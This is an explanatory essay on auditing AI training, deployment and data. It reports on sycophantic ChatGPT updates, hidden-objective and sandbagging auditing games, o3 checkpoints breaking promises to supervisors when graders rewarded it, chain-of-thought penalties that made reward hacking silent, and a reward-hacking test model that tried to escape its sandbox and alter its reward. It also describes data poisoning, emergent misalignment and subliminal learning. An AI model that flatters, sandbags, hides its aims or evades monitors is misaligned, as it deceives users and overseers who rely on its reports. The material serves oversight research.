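On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began moving ChatGPT users to a new version of GPT-4o that was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. Besides praising people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the cause. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and it also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the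 main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that training scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, and that each of two changes shifts the balance by 0.6 points towards flattery. Either change alone leaves the frank answer 0.4 points ahead, but both together put the flattering answer 0.2 points ahead, so training starts to encourage it. The FAA's rule for modified aircraft had a similar weakness.

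OpenAI tested the combined model. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. It released the model because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

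The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because one of its measures was the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the new reward signal used. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the model then scores better in a test that counts those ratings.

A competent evaluation of the finished model would very probably have caught this fault. OpenAI had good reason to run one, because its published rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the document had a whole section on it. Inspecting the training plan earlier could still have helped, because testers who knew that user approval would now earn reward would have had a reason to test for flattery.

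OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and by Sunday had concluded something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Outsiders had trouble identifying the cause. Fortune reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback, and suspected their wording was the cause. OpenAI, which could see the training changes, blamed those changes.

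The company then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It said it would treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and promised to announce subtle updates along with their known limitations. These changes are sensible, but none gives an outside auditor a role.

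### The same weights, worse answers

Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip, including Google's TPUs, and sells them both directly and through Amazon and Google. In August and September 2025, three faults in this machinery overlapped. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the details:

| Fault | Effect | Began | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | From 4 September; everywhere by 18 September |
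| Wrong setting on TPU servers | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; obvious errors in code | 25 August | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | Late August | 4 September for Claude Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Claude Opus 3 |

The routing error at first affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The share peaked at 0.18 per cent for Amazon's customers, and Google's customers were hardly affected.

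A repair exposed the compiler bug. In December 2024, engineers found that the system occasionally dropped the most likely word because different steps of the calculation used different numerical precision, so they added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely words. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

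Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month, about three weeks after the first fault appeared. The complaints were hard to distinguish from the ones users usually make, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because their results were noisy.

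Some arithmetic shows how much the noise matters. Suppose that a tester sends 500 fresh questions through the public service, that the model normally gets 80 per cent right, and that misrouting lowers the chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points. If 0.8 per cent of the questions go astray, the expected score falls by 0.16 points. Chance alone typically moves the score by

√(0.8 × 0.2/500),

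or about 1.8 points. For the fall to be twice as large as the chance variation, the tester would need about 250,000 questions. In the worst hour, about 625 would have been enough.

A check of the servers is far more sensitive. If the tester could see which server handled each request, the chance of finding at least one misrouted request among 500 would be 98 per cent. This assumes that every request starts a new conversation. Anthropic's routing was "sticky" and tended to send follow-up messages to the same server, so if the 500 requests came from ten long conversations that each stayed on one server, the chance would be about 8 per cent. The vaccine testers had the same problem with virus that clumped together.

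These faults didn't exist before the models' release, so no evaluation before then could have found them. Anthropic's remedies were evaluations that better distinguish working from broken systems, continuous evaluations on the servers that customers use, and tools for investigating complaints while protecting users' privacy.

### Claude Code in 2026

In March and April 2026, Claude Code got worse for many users. The models themselves had not changed, and programmers who used them directly noticed no difference. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the surrounding software. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten waits. On 26 March, it tried to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every turn, so the model kept losing the reasoning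 behind its earlier actions. On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of answers. By 20 April, it had reversed or repaired all three changes.

The first change was a deliberate trade-off, since internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence but much shorter waits. An auditor could call it a fault only against a standard for how much loss is acceptable. The second got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and everyday use by staff, many of whom used a different build from the public. The third passed weeks of testing. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop.

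InfoQ (2026) describes an analysis by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching problems first towards editing code straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her claims, but the symptoms she reported are consistent with it. She could do the analysis without access to the company because Claude Code's users had records of their own sessions.

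### Seven units to accept or reject

These cases suggest seven things an auditor could treat as a batch, besides deliveries of training data. The frequencies are rough and apply to large developers.

| Unit | How often it changes | A check that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Every few months | Review the reward signals beforehand; test checkpoints along the way |
| Model version | Every few months; GPT-4o had five major updates in about a year | Evaluate the combined changes; have experts use the model; release it gradually |
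| Fine-tuned variant | With a new feature or customer | Give it and its parent the same prompts; look for its habits in other models |
| System prompt | Every few days or weeks | Run a broad automated evaluation; remove lines one at a time |
| Safeguard settings | Irregularly, and they may differ between groups of users | Send forbidden test requests by every route; confirm that the filters block and log them |
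| Serving configuration | Several times a week | Compare answers across server types; check where requests actually go |
| Period of traffic | Continuously | Sample conversations; count complaints by version; keep records for rechecking |

Faults can pass from one unit to another. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. The reward used to train a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, favoured answers with such creatures in 76.2 per cent of the datasets that investigators checked. The habit then grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers without that personality. OpenAI also reuses model answers as training examples, which can reinforce a habit. It withdrew the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 also had the habit because its training had begun before anyone found the cause. This habit was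 harmless, but a more dangerous one could spread in the same way, so an auditor who rejects a variant also needs to know which later models learned from its answers.

A single line in a chatbot's instructions can affect its behavior as much as a training run. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed a code update that had brought back old instructions and stayed live for 16 hours. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company identified the harmful lines, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". A reviewer who looked only at deliberate edits to the prompt could have missed this change, because it came through other code. Checking the full text that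 the model receives is more reliable.

Safeguards can also be sound but switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that for eleven months Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not cover the platforms on which contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had disabled both the filters and their logs, so an auditor reading the logs would have seen no blocked requests and no sign of a problem. Sending one forbidden test request through a contractor platform would have revealed the gap. Anthropic discovered it in April 2026 and used a model to search the stored conversations. Staff read a sample of the deliberate attack exercises and the 62 flagged conversations that came from neither those exercises nor Anthropic's own teams. They found no clearly concerning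 misuse.

A period of traffic differs from the other units because nobody can reject it in advance. Checking it is closer to the surveillance that linked polio cases to vaccine lot numbers. In August 2025, Anthropic had no clear way to connect complaints to its recent changes. OpenAI had more success with ChatGPT's mentions of goblins once it counted them by personality. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7 per cent of the mentions, nearly 80 times as many per answer as the rest. Recording the model version, prompt and server behind each answer would give it something like a lot number.

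Complaints don't always trace back to one bad batch, though. When users said that OpenAI's programming tool Codex had got worse, Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team had found shifts in behaviour and several smaller faults, but no single large cause.

### Would so many checks halt the work?

Developers can reasonably object that no inspector could keep up with their releases. Claude Code advanced 15 version numbers in ten days, from 2.1.101 on 10 April 2026 to 2.1.116 on 20 April. Reviewing each for three days, one after another, would have taken 45 days. Delay also harms safety, since some updates repair faults.

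The usual reply is to have software check every change and people review only the few that need it. Brundage and colleagues propose deep periodic reviews of slow-changing things such as governance, special reviews after a major release or incident, and continuous automated monitoring of things like server settings. Vadlamani and colleagues also want audits to be fast enough not to obstruct the service. Anthropic has adopted part of this approach for Claude Code. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on every change to the system prompt, and it adds a waiting period and a gradual rollout for any change that might make the model less capable.

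The thresholds are hard to set. The size of an edit is a poor guide, because a one-line prompt change and a routine load adjustment both did noticeable damage. Sorting changes by their measured effect works better but produces false alarms. If a harmless change goes through 100 independent tests, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing by accident, it will fail at least one of them 63 per cent of the time. Repeating only the failed tests on fresh questions, and calling in a person only if one fails again, reduces this to about 1 per cent. However, this makes a small real fault easier to miss, because it can go undetected by passing either the first test or the repeat.

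Gradual rollout limits how many people a fault can reach, but only if someone measures something that would reveal the fault. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both tested changes on small groups first and still missed these faults. A trial of short sessions will also miss a bug that appears only after an hour of idleness.

As with the gas-cooker factory, an outside auditor could approve the system of checks rather than each change, then pick changes at random and confirm that the checks ran and that someone acted on the results. The auditor should sample from the running service as well as the developer's change log, since the log may omit unintended changes.

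## Auditing experiments: what access to training reveals

Access to training helped OpenAI explain its sycophantic update, but one case can't show how much such access helps in general. Researchers have therefore started planting faults in models and counting how often auditors find them. Most of these experiments vary how much of the finished model the auditor can inspect. Few let the auditor see earlier stages, and the best evidence about those stages comes from real training runs at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

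### Four teams and a hidden aim

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model the aim of getting high scores from the software that grades answers in training, and then trained it to conceal that aim. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model was trained on invented documents about what such software rewards, and began to behave accordingly. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

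Three successes in four attempts show that auditors can sometimes find an aim that a model has been trained to hide, but they give only a very rough estimate of how often. If every team has the same chance of success, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that chance runs from 19 to 99 per cent. Four teams are also too few to show which kind of access matters. If one team has less access than the other three, a single failure will fall on that team one time in four even when access makes no difference.

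### Innocent models that look guilty

Marks and colleagues did not include any innocent models, so their teams could not accuse one by mistake. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, included innocent models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One group of researchers trained five models. Two did worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

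A second group had to identify which of the five models were sandbagging. In the first phase they spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity for signs of deception. They judged only one model correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging the three models that weren't sandbagging. This score is discouraging, but it doesn't prove that the methods were worse than chance, since tossing a coin for each model would do that badly about 19 per cent of the time.

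In the second phase, the auditors had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. A sandbagger already has the ability it conceals, so training on a single correct demonstration can bring its score back up. Training exposed the sandbagger the auditors had missed, but they still got only two of the five right. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, and an auditor can't easily tell a recovered ability from a new one.

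Training worked better for removing sandbagging. Training on one demonstration from the test in question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, while demonstrations from other tests did not. An auditor can therefore assess how dangerous a model could be by training it briefly and measuring it again, without deciding whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that models locked with a simple password may be easier to unlock than models whose own goals lead them to underperform.

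None of this involved looking at how the models had been made. The sandbagging models that were hardest to catch had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like ordinary mistakes. An auditor with access to their training files would probably have caught them quickly, because the files would have contained the weaker model's answers. A developer who wanted to deceive an auditor would try to withhold those files.

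### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the search many times. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and invented citations. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess, which gives 56 models. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

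| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain-text continuation, with a second model writing many varied openings | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's side of a conversation, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Putting the first words of an answer in the model's mouth, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Adjusting internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

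The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Tools that do need it raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but made results slightly worse on the models with the stronger training against confession. Honesty adjustments failed partly because the adjusted models confessed to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. The agent also neglected good tools, never using plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it had that tool without the second model's help.

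How a fault got into the model mattered at least as much as the tools. The agent found 51.3 per cent of the faults in models that had read documents describing their own behaviour and had the weaker training against confession, but 22.2 per cent in models that had learned from sample conversations and had the stronger training.

The best tools seem to succeed by recovering parts of the training data. Plain-text continuation did best on the models that had learned from documents, finding the fault more than 80 per cent of the time. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this. When the agent made the model write the user's lines, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations were full of them. An auditor with the training files could have read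 those conversations directly. The agent never got the files, or a copy of the model from before the fault was planted, so a staged audit could find more than 58 per cent.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

An auditor who has two versions of a model can look for whatever changed between them without guessing what the fault might be. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. One uses a language model to describe the differences in ordinary words, and the other looks for differences in internal activity. An improved version of the language-model method did about as well as the other, which is useful to auditors who can't see inside the models.

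*Diff Mining* (2026) uses the scores that a model gives to every possible next word, or piece of a word, before choosing one. Suppose that fine-tuning raises the probability of a telltale word from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent. A reader would see the word four times in a thousand answers instead of once, and would probably not notice. Someone with the probabilities can see the fourfold rise at a single point in the text, and can check whether the same word becomes more likely at thousands of other points. The differences appear even in text unrelated to the planted behaviour. In tests, the method found some hidden objectives that an earlier comparison method had missed.

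### Four checkpoints of o3

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI had access to four checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's model o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so these checkpoints are not the public o3. The researchers wanted to know whether the model was trying to do what its users and developer wanted or what its grader rewarded. Ordinary tests can't distinguish the two when the grader rewards what the users and developer want.

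They therefore changed what the model believed about the grader:

1. They made two copies of a checkpoint.
2. They trained one copy on about 9,000 invented documents in which, for example, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones.
3. They trained the other copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and subtracted the second copy's rate of single quotation marks from the first's.

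A positive difference means that the model favors what the grader prefers. The documents have to give the grader and someone else conflicting tastes, because a helpful model that learns only about the grader's taste may infer that users share it. The researchers trained these beliefs into the model instead of stating them in the prompt, partly because a model might interpret a stated preference as a test.

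They repeated this for three points of style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. This required 36 trained copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the preference for the grader rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while pairings without the grader changed much less. If later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents, the other gaps should have widened too. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

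The researchers then replaced quotation marks with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which it needed to finish its task. They measured how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The odds are the chance of breaking the promise divided by the chance of keeping it. The documents made the late checkpoint honest when it believed honesty would score well. They didn't teach it to lie, since it had been breaking its promise close to 87 per cent of the time before it read any of them.

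The late checkpoint's result would be worrying by itself, and an auditor could get it without any earlier version. Comparing it with the early checkpoint shows that most of this sensitivity developed during the run, while the developer could still have changed the rewards. I find the trend fairly convincing, though it comes from one run of one model. When the researchers tested the method on models trained to please a known authority, it usually identified the right authority, but on three of four sets of tasks it failed to show that a user-pleasing model preferred users to the grader.

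Højmark and colleagues also collect signs of the same thing at Anthropic. Early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated in writing about what a grader would check. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, the model's internal activity showed awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating, or reward hacking. This means taking a shortcut that earns reward without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, found that a second model caught far more cheating when it could read this reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs.

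Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which come from a small run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

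A small example shows why a penalty can have this effect. Say that an honest attempt at a hard task earns an average reward of 0.3, and a shortcut earns 0.9. A penalty of 0.8 applies whenever the reasoning mentions the shortcut. The average rewards are then:

- honest attempt: 0.3;
- shortcut, mentioned: 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1;
- shortcut, not mentioned: 0.9.

Under the penalty, honesty earns more reward than an open shortcut, but a silent shortcut earns more than either. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever of the model's existing behaviors earns the most reward. About one hack in nine was silent from the beginning, so training could strengthen silent hacking.

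An auditor who received only the final model and counted suspicious words in its reasoning would have thought it unusually well behaved. A more careful auditor could still have caught the hacking by comparing the reasoning with the code. If the signs of hacking are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. About 46 of the 126 were never mentioned, up from 11, and 80 were mentioned somewhere, down from 89. The suspicious words therefore declined much faster than the admissions did.

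But testing the final model could not have shown why so many hacks went unmentioned, since some models might simply write less about what they do. The training records give much better evidence of the cause. The reward settings would show that the penalty covered the reasoning, and successive checkpoints would show mentions of hacking becoming rarer as hacking became more common. Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, and there the mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

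An auditor might spot this fault before training starts. *predicting when rl training breaks chain of thought* proposes a way to tell which rewards will make reasoning harder to monitor. The danger arises when a reward is "in conflict" with the reasoning that the task needs. In one experiment, a model tracking coin flips under a length penalty resorted to abbreviations that readers could no longer interpret with certainty. Google's penalty looks like a conflict of this kind, since one part of the reward encouraged shortcuts and another punished the model for writing about them.

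### Broken exercises at Anthropic

Reinforcement learning uses large numbers of training environments, each with a task and a way of scoring it. If the scoring is faulty, the model can learn to cheat. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), a Japanese trade-press report on a statement by Anthropic, the company saw signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 and rolled the run back three days. In April it froze changes to its environments for about a month while it reviewed them. It found problems such as hackable rewards, broken tasks or wrong settings in more than 10 per cent of the environments.

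To find out how much harm this could do, Anthropic trained a test model on 80 real environments that it knew or judged to be hackable. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its isolated computing environment, attack other systems and alter its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models behaved comparably. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* adds that the test model was no worse than the normal one on tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it still refused to help with a terrorist plot unless Anthropic told it that it would be graded and put a grader in plain view.

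This model could therefore pass a standard safety test that has no visible grader. Inspecting the environments would be a much more direct way to find the fault. If 10 per cent of them are faulty, an inspector who checks a random sample of 30 and can recognise the fault on sight has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. However, the released models had apparently been trained in a collection with many bad environments without becoming nearly as dangerous. A broken environment is therefore a hazard, but the inspector needs to test the model to know how much damage the environment did.

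### How far planted faults resemble real ones

These last cases are useful partly because nobody planted the faults. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their models may be too easy to audit, since training on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a model. A fault that arises from months of varied training may be spread more widely. The models in the sandbagging game may instead be too difficult to audit. The game's designers tried hard to beat the auditors, and they trained the underperformance in directly, so the models had no need to write down a plan that someone could read.

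Auditors in these games also know that there is something to find. The AuditBench agent is told to look for a planted behaviour, has ten guesses and loses nothing if nine are wrong. A real auditor may find nothing and has to decide what that means. Suppose that a model is as likely as not to have a hidden fault, and that the search never raises a false alarm. If the search finds a fraction *s* of faults, the chance that a fault remains after a clean result is

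(1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*).

This figure is 30 per cent with the best AuditBench tool. At the average rate for the hardest group of models, it is 44 per cent, only slightly below the 50 per cent the auditor started with.

No experiment here gave some auditors the training records, withheld them from others, and repeated this often enough to measure the difference. Such an experiment is now possible because Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models and training data. It would need about 70 independent audits in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 35 to 58 per cent. That is far too many for human teams that take 160 hours each. Agents completed 896 runs with each set of tools in AuditBench, but repeated runs on one model are not independent. The training files would also need some disguise, because a folder of 40,000 documents about a single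 unwanted behaviour would make the auditor's job trivial. In a real developer's data, the few relevant documents would be scattered among billions of others.

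## Training data checked batch by batch: faults that pass

Developers could have an inspector check each batch of training data before training a model on it. These checks catch some faults well, but they do badly when harmful documents are very rare and can fail completely when every document looks harmless.

### Looking for 250 documents in a billion

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 corrupted documents could plant a hidden fault in a model, regardless of how much clean data it trained on. They tested models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Leading models are much bigger and the planted fault was simple, so 250 is only a rough guide.

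Suppose this holds for a training set of a billion documents. By the formula from the vaccine tests, an inspector who reads a million of them at random has about a 22 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 250 harmful documents. At a minute per document, that would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. A 95 per cent chance would require reading about 12 million documents, which would take about a century. If the developer doubles the training set and the number of harmful documents stays the same, the chance from a million readings drops to 12 per cent.

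Ordinary batch inspection measures the share of faulty items, so it isn't designed for this. The sampling plan for gas cookers usually passes a batch in which 1 per cent of the cookers are faulty. At that rate, a billion documents would include ten million faulty ones.

Software can scan every document. A filter that catches 90 per cent of the harmful documents and wrongly flags one harmless document in 10,000 would flag 225 harmful documents and about 100,000 harmless ones. One person could read all of them in less than a year. But the filter's developers have to know what a harmful document looks like.

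### Insecure code and violent advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. Each answer contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. According to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, a Spanish news report on the work, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time and gave harmful answers to about 20 per cent of questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to the unrelated questions. The fine-tuned model suggested, for instance, that a user who was tired of her husband could hire a hit man. The rate of harmful answers was 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1, according to Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*.

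Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. Their rates of bad behaviour come from open-ended questions that give a model room to misbehave, so they don't show how often it would do so in ordinary use.

The control conditions matter most for an inspector. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training answers contained secure code, or when they contained insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. An inspector who scanned only the code would therefore have found security flaws in both the harmful set and the apparently harmless teaching set.

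Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced emergent misalignment at OpenAI and showed that training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance also causes it. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than blatantly wrong advice, and it is also harder to spot. They traced the effect to internal features that represent unpleasant characters. A model that takes on such a character becomes more likely to produce the flawed answers in its training data, so training strengthens the character and its other habits.

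When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, ordinary tests showed misalignment only once bad ones made up 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code. If a quarter of a batch of health advice were bad, an inspector who can recognise bad advice would almost certainly find some in a sample of 30.

Later work makes it less reassuring. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and tested the resulting models twice. The second time, they added an instruction to write each answer as a piece of Python code, which made the questions look more like the insecure training examples. The rates of misaligned answers were:

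| Model | Ordinary questions, up to 90% insecure code | Code format, 20% insecure code | Code format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment appeared even when only 5 per cent of the mixture was insecure code. A sample of 60 examples would probably include at least one insecure example, so the flaws are easy to find. It is much harder to decide what they mean, because honest programmers also write plenty of code with security flaws. The teaching examples had seemed harmless, but GPT-4.1 trained on them misbehaved when the test questions resembled the training requests.

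Reading the training data does help people test the model afterwards. In another of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, 20 per cent of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The trained GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. A tester who hadn't seen the recipes would be unlikely to think of asking about fishing trips.

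An auditor may be able to choose such questions systematically. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's internal representations. The trained model's answers tended to be more misaligned on questions closer to that data. An auditor can make this measurement before training begins and use it to predict where damage from a bad batch is likely to show. Making that prediction is easier than establishing that a batch is good.

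Some data changes a model's behaviour without containing any error. Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to give the 19th-century names of birds. A fact-checker could have approved every name, but the model then behaved like a person of that century in general, asserting for example that a woman's place was in the home. Similarly, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained several models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. According to the summary in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more. Yet an inspector would have little reason to reject a thoughtful article about the dangers of AI.

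### A liking for owls, passed on in numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a case in which even an expert reader would see nothing relevant in the data. They called it subliminal learning: one model picks up a trait from another through data that has no apparent connection with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which in the case of owls goes as follows:

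1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love owls, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student chose the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before training, according to MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026). Students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher also sometimes encouraged violence or crime, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

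Cloud and colleagues found that transfer depended on the two models having a common origin, and they proved a theorem that helps to explain why. Suppose that both start with the same weights and that training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount *d*. Let *J* be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. To see whether this agrees with the teacher's own movement, one multiplies the two:

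*d* · *J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|².

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves partly in the teacher's direction whenever the teacher's change affects those outputs, even if they have nothing to do with owls. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different *J*, so the expression is no longer a square and the student may move toward or away from the teacher.

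The proof covers only a first small step of training. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that this doesn't guarantee the same agreement through a long training run, especially once the teacher has moved far from the common starting point. The proof also concerns a student that imitates the teacher's outputs directly, whereas the student in the owl experiment was trained only on numbers sampled from the teacher.

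Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it fragile. In their tests, it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small add-on and takes less compute. It also depended on the prompt. One student model named the wolf in 50 per cent of its answers when given the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13 per cent without it, close to the untrained model's 9 per cent.

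Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer after training all the weights of a small model. Transfer did not require teacher and student to share an origin, but it was far weaker when they didn't. When they were copies of the same model, 97 per cent of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any untreated student did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had been trained on their data in a different order, 19 per cent did, typically by less than one point.

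Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that kept only the frequency of each number. Between 40 and 92 per cent of the trait's transfer survived in three versions of one small model, but only 5 to 36 per cent survived in another family of models. An auditor who had lists from an unbiased copy of the teacher for comparison might notice that some numbers were too common. That would be a reason to ask questions, but the frequencies alone would not reveal that the trait was a fondness for owls.

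### Good batches, bad model

Training examples all change the same weights, so the effect of one batch can depend on the others. This differs from combining two good lots of cookers in a factory, which makes a larger good lot because one cooker's valve doesn't affect another's. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that harmful examples with little or no effect alone can take effect when combined with clean ones. An inspector could therefore correctly report that two batches each did no harm alone, and training on both could still produce a faulty model.

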